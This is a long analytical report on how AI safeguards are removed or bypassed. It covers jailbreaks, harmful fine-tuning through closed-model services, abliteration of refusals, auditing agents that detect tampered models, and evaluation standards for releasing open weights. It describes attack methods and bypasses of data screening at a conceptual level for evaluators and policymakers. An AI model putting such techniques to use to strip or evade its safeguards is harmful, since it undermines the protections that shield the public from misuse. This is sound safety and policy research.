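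Zhu and colleagues studied one family of models, and most of the jailbreaks they used no longer get past Anthropic's filters. They also assumed that jailbreaks reduce a model's ability on harmless questions as much as on harmful ones. Even so, they advise developers not to rely on this loss of ability in their safety cases.

### What skilled attackers keep

The universal jailbreaks found by the UK's AI Security Institute produced answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. This is compatible with many published jailbreaks making answers much less accurate, because an expert who notices that an attack has this effect can discard it and look for another.

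Some of the institute's timings take this into account. Its experts took 20 minutes with an open-weight model and five hours with a closed one to find an attack that kept the answers this accurate. The 10 minutes and seven hours for two leading models are based only on compliance. The institute warns that compliance may not indicate risk, because it does not show whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could use it.

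### TamperBench's limit on lost ability

Removing a model's safeguards can leave most of its ability intact. Fine-tuning largely preserved accuracy in Nikolić and colleagues' tests, and gpt-oss kept its general capability scores after OpenAI trained it not to refuse. But an attacker who trains a model too aggressively can ruin its capabilities.

TamperBench therefore limits the loss to 10% of the model's original general capability score, which Hossain and colleagues measure with MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Qwen3-8B starts at 59%, for example, so its score has to stay above about 53%.

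Loosening the limit to 20% raised harmfulness scores further, most noticeably for two small models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B. With no limit, the fully fine-tuned version of Qwen3-8B with the highest harmfulness score got only 18% on MMLU-Pro. An evaluator who looked only at harmfulness would have picked this badly damaged model as the worst case, though it could probably give an attacker much less help than a version with a slightly lower harmfulness score.

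This can happen because the harmfulness scores come from StrongREJECT, which does not check whether answers are correct. In TamperBench, the defenses CTRL and T-Vaccine cut the MMLU-Pro scores of two Llama models from 38–46% to 7–9% before any attack. One of the defended models often copied an answer from the examples in its prompt or repeated the word "assistant". But after malicious tampering, the defended models still had average harmfulness scores of at least 0.70 out of 1.

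The 10% limit does not exclude models already damaged by a defense, because it compares each model with its own score just before the attack and so measures only the damage done by the attacker. The later fine-tuning may also have repaired some of the earlier damage, so the harmfulness scores alone can't show how useful these models would be to an attacker.

The limit is a rough screen in other ways too. When MMLU-Pro scores fell by at least 10%, scores for following instructions, conversation, mathematics and programming also fell by at least 10% in 79% to 89% of cases, depending on the test. A large fall therefore strongly suggests wider damage, but a model that passes could still have lost a particular skill. The MMLU-Pro scores were also based on only 560 questions. At a score of 45%, the margin of error is about four points, nearly as large as the 4.5-point fall that the limit allows.

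### Editing refusals out of large models

Researchers often call it abliteration when someone removes a model's refusals by editing its weights directly. Some counterterrorism specialists are unsure how well this works on the largest models and expect the edited model to perform worse in many cases. If they are right, a model's size gives it some protection beyond the cost of running it.

Measurements so far show little loss of general knowledge. In *Not All Refusals Are Equal*, Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin (2026) partly removed refusals from 24 open-weight models with up to about a trillion weights. Scores on MMLU, an older, easier version of MMLU-Pro, fell by at most 2.8 percentage points. In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026), similar edits changed the MMLU scores of six models with 8 to 32 billion weights by at most 2.1 points. *Eliciting Harmful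 Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) reports a small drop for Llama 3.3 70B on 20 harmless chemistry tasks, from 0.87 to 0.81 on the study's own scale.

These results are evidence against the idea that editing usually does severe damage to a large model's abilities, but they don't rule out smaller or more specialized losses. The 24 models still refused many requests, and a more thorough edit might reduce their abilities further. The largest of them is also only about a third the size of Kimi K3. In addition, MMLU can miss small losses because the model only has to pick the right letter. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (2025) points out that mathematics problems are more sensitive, since a small error in one step can make the final answer wrong.

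An edited model can also change in ways that tests of ability do not detect. In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, Fafuła (2026) gave the original and edited versions of two models, with 26 and 30 billion weights, reports on 60 Polish companies and asked whether each share price would rise or fall over the following week. The original models never refused this task, so any change after the edit was a side effect. Across 21,600 decisions, the edited versions predicted a rise more often, by 12.2 percentage points for one model and 7.4 for the other. One also became slightly less confident in its predictions and the other more confident.

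Both edited models still followed instructions well, and neither they nor the originals had any skill at predicting prices. The study therefore shows a change in judgment rather than a loss of ability. It is the work of one researcher and covers only two models. The evidence that editing changes how large models behave is currently stronger than the evidence that it makes them much less capable.

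### More compliance, less danger

In a hypothetical example, a model answers technical questions with 85% accuracy when it doesn't refuse. Evaluators try two jailbreaks on the same 100 harmful requests and have experts check the answers.

| | Jailbreak A | Jailbreak B |
|---|---|---|
| Requests answered | 60 | 90 |
| Share of answers that are correct | 80% | 30% |
| Correct answers | 48 | 27 |
| Jailbreak tax | 6% | 65% |

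Jailbreak B's compliance rate is 1.5 times A's, but B produces just over half as many correct answers. This calculation uses the accuracy of the harmful answers, unlike the safety gap.

The difference matters most to a novice, who may have no way to tell which answers are wrong. With B, 63 of the 90 answers are wrong, compared with 12 of 60 with A. An expert could discard many of B's errors and would find B more useful than a novice would. Someone with both jailbreaks could use A first and try B only on the requests that A failed to unlock, so B still adds some risk.

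### Which measurements belong together

Evaluators should report a compliance rate together with the accuracy of the answers, and should measure both for the same attack on the same version of the model. If they take the highest compliance rate from one fine-tuning run and the best test score from another, there may be no single model that achieves both. Combining one jailbreak's success rate with the average drop in accuracy across a whole collection of jailbreaks is misleading for the same reason.

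Evaluators also need the model's accuracy without refusals, so that they can tell whether bypassing the safeguards reduced its accuracy or it already lacked the skill. But the accuracy that remains matters more than the percentage lost, because a strong model can lose a lot and still be more dangerous than a weaker one that loses nothing. On the cloning problems, jailbreaks reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by about a quarter, but it still got 73.2% right, compared with 57.6% for Haiku 4.5 without a jailbreak.

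Tests of remaining capability should resemble the harm being assessed. A multiple-choice score may be enough to show that a model kept its knowledge, but assessing the risk of long laboratory projects or cyberattacks requires tasks with many steps, where the model may have lost more capability. It also helps to use several kinds of test. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026), for instance, compares original and edited models on general knowledge, mathematics, following instructions and programming.

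A developer who argues that a bypass would leave its model too impaired to be dangerous has to show this for the attacks that preserve the most ability. Zhu and colleagues would accept a lower estimate of the danger on these grounds only after tests of the specific model, jailbreak and task.

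## Whether keeping the weights private prevents removal by fine-tuning

Keeping a model's weights private doesn't rule out the removal of its safeguards by fine-tuning, because some providers of closed-weight models sell fine-tuning as a service. The customer uploads examples, the provider trains a customized version of the model on them, and the customer uses that version through the provider's API. The customer can therefore change what the model refuses without ever getting the weights. Keeping the weights private does, however, give the provider several chances to prevent or undo the removal.

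### Ten harmful examples in 2023

In 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, through the company's public service, and Meta's open-weight Llama-2-Chat. They summarized the results for policymakers in Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024). Ten harmful examples were enough to make both models answer most harmful requests, and the training on OpenAI's service cost less than $0.20. The altered models also helped with tasks the examples hadn't covered. The researchers took this as a sign that the training had removed refusals in general rather than taught the models new behavior.

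Fine-tuning both models on popular, harmless datasets also weakened refusals, though less than the harmful examples did. A customer with no bad intentions could therefore weaken a model's safeguards without noticing.

### Losing safeguards by accident

*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, examined this accidental loss in two small open-weight models, a Llama with 1 billion weights and a Mistral with 7 billion. The researchers fine-tuned each model on each of two widely used sets of general questions and answers, which had 14,624 pairs apiece and no questions about safety. They then sent the models 440 unsafe requests in 44 categories and counted how many the models fulfilled. The share rose substantially after fine-tuning for every combination of model and dataset.

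To find out why, the researchers had the Llama model write its own answers to the same questions and then fine-tuned it on those. It ended up much less harmful than when it was trained on the original answers, so the damage seems to come mostly from new content rather than the training process itself. This is a problem for customers, who usually fine-tune a model to teach it new material.

By contrast, the fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o-mini were safer on average than the original, although scores varied a lot. Fraser and colleagues made them through OpenAI's service for $17 to $38 each. They suspect that OpenAI adds safety measures during training or when it serves the model, but outsiders can't see which. When the fine-tuned versions did comply with requests for hateful text, some of their answers were more toxic than the original model's. Because the training data was harmless, the improvement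 in average safety is evidence of protection against accidental loss of safeguards, not against attackers.

### The stages of a fine-tuning service

When a customer uploads fine-tuning data, the provider knows which account sent it and can refuse the customer. The developer of an open-weight model usually never learns who fine-tunes it or on what data. Requiring a minimum amount of data does little to stop an attacker, because OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* sets the minimum at ten examples, which was enough to remove safeguards in 2023. Evaluators can assess a provider's control over accounts by measuring how long a banned customer takes to regain access, as Clymer and colleagues do in their example safety case.

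The provider can then screen the data and refuse to train on it. According to Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, the company checks uploaded data for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm. If it finds too much, the job fails and the customer learns which categories caused the failure. Customers can't change the thresholds. Evaluators assess a screen like this by running it on datasets they know to be harmful or harmless and reporting the share of each that it rejects.

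Screening training data can block legitimate files or miss harmful ones, and both errors are hard to avoid. Anthropic fine-tuned Claude 3 Haiku to recognize insults, threats and explicit content in online comments, which raised its accuracy from 81.5% to 99.6%, according to Anthropic's *Fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock*. The training data would naturally include such comments, so a screen that rejected all offensive text would block a useful product. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a customer complains that OpenAI rejected a training file even though OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged nothing in it. Researchers have also got harmful fine-tuning past OpenAI's data screening. Harmless data can weaken refusals too, and a screen for harmful content would not catch it.

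Some kinds of fine-tuning don't use example answers. Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models* describes one in which the customer supplies prompts and a function that scores the model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A provider that offers this needs to examine what the function rewards as well as the uploaded text.

*Antibody* (2026) describes the provider as having full control over the training process. The provider can mix in examples of refusals, limit how far the weights move, or start from a model hardened against tampering. An open-weight developer can only harden the model before release. Researchers usually assess these defenses by fine-tuning on a mixture of harmful and harmless data, then measuring how often the model gives harmful answers and how well it does the customer's task. They measure task performance because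 a defense that stops the model from learning the task would be useless to the customer.

After training, the provider can test the new version before letting the customer use it. OpenAI tests it in 13 categories, each with its own pass mark, and blocks it if too many answers in any category fail. Microsoft tests it in simulated conversations and also blocks versions that fail. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* describes an optional evaluation, but the customer chooses what it measures, such as fluency, so it is not a safety check.

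A failed test doesn't show the provider how to repair the model. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) points out that the provider may not know which examples damaged the model or how it changed, and that the customer may fine-tune it again with other data. The provider can still discard the fine-tuned version and keep the original, which a developer can't do when the version is on somebody else's computer.

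Finally, the customized model runs on the provider's machines, which according to *Surgery* (2026) makes the provider fully responsible for its safety. The provider can put filters around the model, monitor how customers use it and shut it down. For example, partway through tests by Fraser and colleagues, OpenAI warned them that it had flagged their account for generating political campaign text, almost certainly because of ten of the test questions. They dropped those questions and continued. Evaluators can assess this stage by red-teaming a fine-tuned version with its filters and monitoring switched on, because results for the original model may not apply to it.

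### How many harmful versions an audit catches

Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, measured how well several of these checks work when a provider combines them. Their auditor was an AI agent that could read the training data, question the model before and after fine-tuning, and run tests. It then rated the risk from 0 to 10. They tested it on eight harmful and five harmless versions of OpenAI models, all of which had passed through the company's own fine-tuning service, and repeated each audit 20 times. Ordinary moderation of the training data detected none of the eight harmful versions.

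| What the auditor could use | Harmful versions caught with no false alarms | Harmful versions caught with 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| A standard set of harmful requests | 0.6% | 19.4% |
| The training data | 18.1% | 23.1% |
| All tools | 6.2% | 56.2% |
| The training data and both models, with a lead auditor reviewing ten audits | 49.4% | 50.7% |

Testing the finished model with standard requests caught few harmful versions because some looked fairly safe unless the auditor first used the data to work out what to ask. A provider that checks the data and the model without using what it finds in one to examine the other can therefore miss a good deal.

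The 56.2% detection rate is less reliable than it looks. Each row for a single auditor covers only 100 audits of harmless versions, so a 1% false alarm rate means one false alarm, and allowing that one raised the detection rate from 6.2% to 56.2%. Having a lead auditor review ten audits gave much steadier results, but it required running ten audits instead of one.

Even a 1% false-positive rate could create a lot of work. Suppose a provider receives 10,000 fine-tuning jobs, ten of them malicious. At the rates in the study, it would catch about six of the ten and wrongly flag about 100 harmless jobs. Staff would have to review the flagged jobs, or the provider would have to reject about 17 harmless jobs for every malicious one it caught.

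Some false alarms also had a real cause. One version, trained on Kashmiri text, occasionally failed to refuse harmful requests, though its answers weren't very helpful. Egler and colleagues counted it as harmless because nobody had meant to weaken it, but a provider might still want to know about the failures. The study covered only checks made before customers used the models. Filters and monitoring could catch some of what the auditor missed, so a complete service could have a higher detection rate than the auditor's 56.2%.

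### What a single check can miss

Safety scores also vary by chance. Fraser and colleagues trained each model five times, changing only the random seed, a number that determines the chance elements of training. The largest difference was in a Llama model, which fulfilled 73% of the unsafe requests with one seed and 82% with another. Scores also varied when they tested a single fine-tuned version five times, generally by more than for the original models. One version responded to a racist request with a reprimand in one run and fulfilled it in another.

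Making the choice of words more random also raised the average harmfulness of the fine-tuned Llama models but had no clear effect on the Mistral ones. Customers can often change how random the choice is, so a provider that tests a model at only one setting may miss how it behaves at others.

A pass is therefore evidence only about the version the provider tested. A customer who retrains on the same data gets a different version, which needs its own test. The intermediate copies that OpenAI saves during training and lets customers use also need their own tests.

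A short test can also pass a bad version by luck. In an invented example, a provider blocks any version that gives harmful answers to more than 5% of test requests. If the answers are independent, the chances of passing are:

| True rate of harmful answers | Chance of passing with 100 requests | Chance of passing with 300 requests |
|---|---|---|
| 3%, which is acceptable | 92% | 98% |
| 8%, which is too high | 18% | 3% |

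A customer who submitted five jobs, each producing a version with the 8% rate, would have a 63% chance of getting at least one through the shorter test and about a 14% chance with the longer one. The longer test also wrongly blocks fewer acceptable versions. Asking the same 100 questions three times would help less, because a model tends to fail on the same ones each time. The provider can also notice when an account's jobs fail repeatedly and investigate.

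Providers also change their checks. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, another post on OpenAI's forum, a customer reports that a dataset that had passed before now failed with the same seed and settings. A reply said that OpenAI had released an update to prevent this from happening again. The post suggests that a past result may not predict the next one even when the customer changes nothing, though it doesn't establish what went wrong.

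### Fine-tuning services in 2026

OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform. It stopped accepting new organizations on May 7, 2026, and on July 2 it excluded existing ones that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new fine-tuning jobs until January 6, 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires the models they are based on, which it will do on January 14, 2027 for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. OpenAI gave no reason for the closure in its published timetable, so the closure isn't evidence that it judged the safety risk too high.

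Other companies still offer fine-tuning. As of November 2026, Google Cloud lets customers fine-tune Gemini models on example answers, on preferences between answers, or by reinforcement learning, which Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite support. In July, AWS listed Amazon's Nova 2 Lite and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku among the models that customers could fine-tune on its Bedrock service. Microsoft (2026) expanded reinforcement fine-tuning of OpenAI's o4-mini in April.

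Microsoft also took on some of the demand OpenAI was turning away. It invited OpenAI's customers to move their GPT-4o training data to its platform by March 31, 2026, and plans to serve fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o until March 31, 2027. When several companies offer the same model, one company's decision to stop offering fine-tuning doesn't end customers' access to it.

Most of these models are small or old by the standards of late 2026. An attacker who removed their safeguards would get a model much less capable than Claude Fable 5.1 or GPT-6.2 Astra. Keeping the strongest models out of fine-tuning services may therefore reduce the danger more than any of the checks, though customers then cannot adapt those models.

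### How far private weights still protect

Stanford HAI's brief concludes that a closed-weight model with a fine-tuning service is much closer in risk to an open-weight model than the usual distinction suggests. It therefore advises policymakers to focus more on how people use models and on reducing risks, and less on whether a model is open or closed. The 2023 experiment is good evidence for the brief's conclusion, since the same ten examples worked on both an open-weight and a closed-weight model and cost almost nothing. Egler and colleagues' results suggest that prevention was still unreliable two years later.

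The main argument for a lasting difference between private and open weights is that the provider keeps some control over a private model after its safeguards are removed. A customer of a fine-tuning service has no weights to publish, so the altered model can't spread as an open-weight model without safeguards can. The customer could share access to it, but every request would still pass through the provider's machines. A filter there might block the request, and the provider could shut the model down for everyone at once.

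How much a provider's power to intervene helps depends on the harm. As with jailbreaks, a late response can still interrupt a project that needs months of help, but not one that needs only a few answers. This power also helps only if the provider looks for misuse and acts on what it finds.

A provider that offers fine-tuning therefore can't rely on tests of its standard model. It needs to know the most harmful version that a customer could get past its checks, what that version can do with the service's filters in place, and how quickly the provider would detect and withdraw it. If the checks before deployment are weak and nobody monitors use, the model may be nearly as risky as an open-weight model of similar ability, though the provider can still improve its checks.

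## What should be shown before weights are published

A developer can't recall weights that people have downloaded, so the evidence for publishing them has to come before release. Developers and governments disagree about what that evidence should show. Some ask how much danger a release would add beyond what people can already do, while others set a level of danger that no published model may reach, whatever else is available.

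### The case for judging the added risk

Marginal risk is the danger that an open model adds beyond that of closed models or older technology. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor et al., 2024) proposes a framework for assessing it. The assessor names a threat, works out how much risk people already faced from it and how well they could defend themselves, and then looks for evidence that the open model adds to that risk.

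Kapoor and colleagues think much of the disagreement about open models arises because studies cover different parts of this comparison and make different assumptions. For example, researchers might show that a model correctly answers questions about a dangerous pathogen but not check whether a search engine would have done as well. Kapoor and colleagues found the marginal risk low in some cases, but judged the research insufficient to estimate it for several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons.

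The main argument for this approach is that withholding a model protects nobody if attackers can download an equally capable one. OpenAI relied partly on this argument when it released gpt-oss.

The idea of marginal risk has also influenced US policy. SIIA (2024), a software industry association, cites a report from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration that recommends a marginal risk framework for open-weight models. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), applies only to the additional or new risk that a model introduces. It tells developers to consider the tools attackers already have, the physical materials they would still need and how well society could defend itself.

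### The choice of baseline

A marginal risk estimate depends heavily on what the assessor compares the model with.

| Comparison | Example | What a good result shows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing open-weight models | Thinking Machines Lab's assessment of Inkling | People with private copies gain little | The baseline rises with each more capable release |
| The most capable models, open or closed | Moonshot AI's rule for Kimi K3.1 Pro | The release does not create a new level of ability | Attackers may be unable to use the closed models freely |
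| A fixed level of danger | OpenAI's High threshold, used for gpt-oss | The model's total danger is below the level | Somebody has to choose and justify the level |

Moonshot aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). That frontier includes closed models, so a company could follow the rule and still publish the most dangerous hacking model ever available for download.

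Whether a closed model belongs in the baseline should depend on how hard it is to misuse. FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 with few resources and found none for Claude Fable 5. Grok 4.5 is close to being a tool an attacker can use, at least in the subjects where those jailbreaks worked, but Fable 5 is not. Red-team results for closed models therefore bear on the decision to publish an open one. If a closed model is hard to misuse, an assessor who compares only its abilities with the open model's will understate what the open model adds.

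### Small steps and a moving baseline

Wallace and colleagues' worry about small steps adding up can be put in numbers. Suppose each new model may score at most *m* points above the best open-weight model on a test of hacking ability. If the best model scores *b* at the start, then after *n* releases the best score can be as high as:

*b* + *n* × *m*

If the score starts at 20% and each release may raise it by up to four points, ten releases could raise it to 60%, and all would pass. A fixed limit of 40% would block the sixth release.

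The baseline also rises without anyone planning it. A developer that misses the standard in July may meet it in December with the same model, because a competitor has since published a better one. The standard therefore depends on the least cautious developer.

Defenders of marginal risk can reply that the comparison is right at every step. If a model that scores 40% is already public, withholding a second one with the same abilities does little good, however the first came to be released. This reply is strong when the new model only matches what exists, but much weaker when it goes slightly further, because small gains accumulate. A new model with the same score can also add risk if it is cheaper to run, easier to fine-tune or less likely to refuse.

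A fixed threshold prevents the accumulation but has other problems. The developer has to explain why danger becomes unacceptable at that level, and METR was not satisfied with OpenAI's explanation for its High threshold. A threshold based on a test score may become a poor measure of danger as attackers' methods and society's defenses change. Once another company has published a model above the threshold, a developer that still withholds its own model gives up the benefits of release and may prevent little harm.

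Developers can use both standards, as OpenAI did. A fixed level seems the better main test for an irreversible decision. A developer whose model exceeds that level could still argue that equally dangerous models are already public, but it should have to make that argument openly and fine-tune those models as thoroughly as its own.

### What people gain from open weights

An assessment that counts only harm will always favor keeping weights private. The UK AI Security Institute lists several benefits of publishing them. An organization can run an open-weight model on its own machines without sending data to the developer, adapt it to its own work, and rely on it without worrying that a provider will change or retire it. Researchers can do safety work that requires the weights. Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek R1, whose release let independent researchers study the safety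 of a model near the frontier. They also note that open weights help spread power over AI.

Open-weight models can also be much cheaper, for attackers as well as for other users. In the institute's tests, a long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although V4-Pro didn't get as far.

Marginal reasoning applies to these benefits too. If a similar open-weight model already exists, a new one adds less risk, but it also adds less benefit for researchers and small companies. A developer can't fairly weigh the full benefits of open weights in general against only the added risk of its own model.

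### How far open models trail closed ones

The delay between the release of a closed model and an open-weight model of similar ability affects both the baseline and the time people have to prepare. For its July 2026 estimate of this delay, the institute compared models on 70 short hacking tasks and on simulated networks. For each open-weight model, it looked for an earlier closed model that performed about as well and counted the months between their releases.

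GLM-5.2, released in June, matched Claude Opus 4.6 from February on the short tasks. On The Last Ones, the 32-step network attack, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025. These comparisons give the range of four to seven months. The seven-month figure is less well supported because the institute has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. The institute also thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models, since it made no special effort to maximize their performance.

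In July it was unclear whether open-weight models would soon repeat the large jump that closed models had made in April. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on December 8, suggests that they have. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out in October, and its weights followed in November. On three new simulated networks, it performed about as well as Mythos 5, a closed model from June. The institute concludes that the gap between open-weight and closed models has broadly held while open-weight models have become more capable.

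### Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Mythos 5

The detailed results appear in Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*.

| Simulated network | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Doing Life, a small corporate network | 3 complete attacks in 10 attempts | 2 complete attacks in 10 attempts |
| A harder version of Doing Life | 1 complete attack | None, but it came close |
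| Zero Energy, the hardest | None | None |

Faisal (2026) reports in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* that the evaluators disabled the safeguards on Mythos 5 but used Kimi K3.1 Pro as released, through its programming interface. Both models had the same hacking tools and no internet access. Kimi didn't refuse any of the tasks, so the evaluators didn't need to jailbreak or modify it.

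This is a reasonably fair comparison of ability, because refusals didn't limit either model. If anything, it may understate what Kimi could do after further training. But the two models pose different risks, because only Kimi is available to the public in the form the evaluators tested.

Kimi K3.1 Pro complied with almost none of FAR.AI's plain harmful requests, so a developer relying on an overall refusal rate would have missed that the model would attempt these attacks. Removing security data from its later training also didn't stop it from matching a leading closed model from four months earlier.

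Ten attempts are too few for a precise comparison. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate of about 7% to 65%, and two in ten with about 3% to 56%. Nobody was defending the networks, and the institute warns that the results don't necessarily show that a model could break into a well-defended one. The firmer finding is that a model anyone can download completed attacks on a network with basic protections, at about $42 per success.

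The result can also be used to test Moonshot's rule. Two closed models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, have completed Zero Energy, so Kimi K3.1 Pro did not extend the absolute frontier. But the institute calls it the first open-weight model to reach Mythos 5's level. The release therefore passed a comparison with all models but would probably have failed one limited to open-weight models. Moonshot's own test instead put DeepSeek V4.1-Flash slightly ahead, which is one reason for outsiders to run the comparison.

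### What the lag gives a decision-maker

The institute describes the gap as preparation time. Defenders with access to the best closed models can use them to find and fix weaknesses before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. In June the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using Mythos. By November people in any country could download a model that performed about as well on the institute's tests. Restricting the closed model may have delayed wider access to the ability by several months, but it could not prevent it permanently.

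A government can also use the lag between closed and open-weight models to forecast threats. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to match today's most capable closed models in 2027, so a ministry or hospital can test its systems now against attacks that many more people may be able to attempt next year.

Developers of open-weight models can also learn from closed models, because people will often have used a closed model of similar ability for months before the open one is ready to publish. NIST recommends collecting evidence from such closed models on how often people misuse them, how useful they are for harmful tasks and how well their safeguards work. This evidence is likely to underestimate the danger of an open release, because providers of closed models were blocking requests and closing accounts.

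The lag is not guaranteed. It has narrowed since 2025, and the institute has measured it only for cybersecurity. It also depends partly on when developers decide to publish.

### What the EU Code and the NIST guide ask for

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out steps that companies can follow to meet their duties under the European Union's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter covers only models with systemic risk, which broadly means the most capable ones. Companies can choose whether to sign the Code, but they must still meet the Act's duties. The EU's AI Office can enforce those duties from 2026 for new models and from 2027 for existing ones, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*.

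NIST's guide is voluntary and unfinished. A March 2026 update to *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (Werner, 2024) still lists the second draft, from January 2025, as the latest version.

| | EU Code | NIST draft |
|---|---|---|
| **Main standard** | Levels of capability that the developer defines and justifies, with a safety margin | Risk added to that of existing tools, with an optional margin of safety |
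| **Refusal** | Gives refusal training as an example of a safeguard; the developer reports which topics the model should refuse | Gives refusal training as an example of a safeguard |
| **Exploitation** | Safeguards must be robust enough against attacks such as jailbreaks | Red teams try to misuse the model with resources like a real attacker's |
| **Removal** | Safeguards must be robust enough against attacks such as fine-tuning | Evaluators may fine-tune the model to find its full ability, and red teams should consider attackers who have the weights |
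| **Open weights** | No separate standard, but the developer must take its release plans into account | No separate standard, but it suggests offering a hosted version first |

Both documents therefore cover all three cases. Neither specifies a required refusal rate, a number of red-team hours or how much fine-tuning a model has to withstand, so developers choose their own pass marks and have to defend them.

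The Code asks for more testing of a safeguard if the developer relies on it more heavily to call the risk acceptable. For an open-weight model, this leaves two main ways to justify a release. The developer can show that the model has too little dangerous ability to pose an unacceptable risk even without its safeguards, in which case it matters less whether the refusals can be removed. Or it can show that the safeguards still work when people have the weights, which would be hard with the defenses researchers have tested so far.

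In either case, the developer's evaluators must be as skilled as the attackers they are worried about, and the Code mentions fine-tuning as one method. The developer's report to the AI Office must also compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when evaluators have drawn out the model's full ability. That comparison resembles the safety gap, although the Code requires no particular formula. Reporting only the released model's refusals would not meet this requirement.

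NIST's approach to red-teaming helps distinguish exploitation from removal of safeguards. NIST suggests considering each level of access, from a limited programming interface to the weights themselves, and finding the lowest level at which the red team succeeds. A weakness that the team can exploit with typed requests alone affects both hosted and downloaded copies. If the team succeeds only by changing the weights, keeping them private may be an effective safeguard.

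### How the Code uses comparisons

Samwald and colleagues also allow a developer to do less work if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant tests, apart from small differences that don't materially increase the risk, and it must not pose any materially different threat.

This is a marginal comparison, but it partly addresses the problem of small steps. The reference model must have been fully assessed or have been on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025, so a developer can't easily use a model that skipped parts of the assessment as the reference for the next one. The developer must also know the reference model well, including its design and safeguards, so having a competitor's weights may not be enough.

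The exception for older models is a weakness because some of them never had a full assessment. If the reference later turns out to be unsafe, the developer has six months to find a new one or complete the assessment it skipped. This is also a weakness, because neither step can undo the release if the weights are already public.

The Code also requires developers to protect their models against theft, but exempts any model less capable than at least one open-weight model. This makes sense for a single model, since a thief would gain little from weights worse than free ones. But the baseline rises with each more capable open release, which can extend the exemption to more closed models.

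Other governments are considering rules aimed at particular abilities. In October 2026 China proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of AI tools that find software flaws. The proposal was still open for public comment when Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro. It is unclear how export controls would work for weights that anyone can download.

### What developers have published so far

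Casper and colleagues observed that gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model whose developer had published adversarial fine-tuning tests from before the release. Thinking Machines Lab has since described a fine-tuning study of the worst-case abilities of its Inkling models, but these were not among the most capable models at their release. Accounts of the Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3 releases describe removed training data and outside evaluations, but no malicious fine-tuning. The observation may therefore still hold for frontier open-weight models.

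This is a serious gap in the evidence, because the few people who could fine-tune a model as large as Kimi K3.1 Pro are also the attackers best placed to do serious harm. In cybersecurity, the gap may matter less for a model that already attempts every attack, because it has no refusals to remove. A developer would still need to know how much further training could improve the model's hacking.

### Staged release

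A developer can gather evidence before it gives up control by using a staged release. It first offers the model as a hosted service, perhaps only to selected users, and publishes the weights later if the results are good enough. The EU Code and the NIST draft both list this option. Casper and colleagues explain that partial access lets a developer notice unexpected uses and change its safeguards or release plans while it still can.

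The hosted stage mainly provides evidence about refusal and exploitation. The developer sees what people ask for, which jailbreaks they try and which harmless requests the model refuses. It provides little evidence about the removal of safeguards by fine-tuning, because ordinary users can't change the weights. To get that evidence, the developer has to fine-tune the model or give trusted testers secure access to the weights. The developer should also have people test the model without its external filters.

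Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on what it might reveal. Let *p* be the chance that the model is too dangerous to publish, *q* the chance that testing during the delay would show this, and *L* the net harm from publishing it anyway. If each month of delay costs *B* in lost benefits, waiting *d* months is worthwhile when:

*p* × *q* × *L* > *d* × *B*

In an invented example, *p* is 2%, *q* is 30%, *L* is 1,000 units of harm and *B* is 2 units a month. The left side is 6, which justifies a delay of up to three months. If a similar model were already public and *L* were only 100, the same calculation would justify about nine days. Marginal risk therefore belongs even in a cautious policy, because it helps determine how long a developer should wait. The numbers are hard to estimate, but under this formula a delay without good tests achieves little, because the value of waiting is close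 to zero when *q* is close to zero.

Moonshot's recent releases, Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro, each gave outside testers only 11 days between the launch and the company's deadline for publishing the weights. UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment of K3 just in time, but the UK institute's comparison of K3.1 Pro with Mythos 5 appeared about five weeks after the deadline, too late to affect the decision. Under the EU Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations of this kind. Outside testers could still meet a short deadline if they got access before the public launch.

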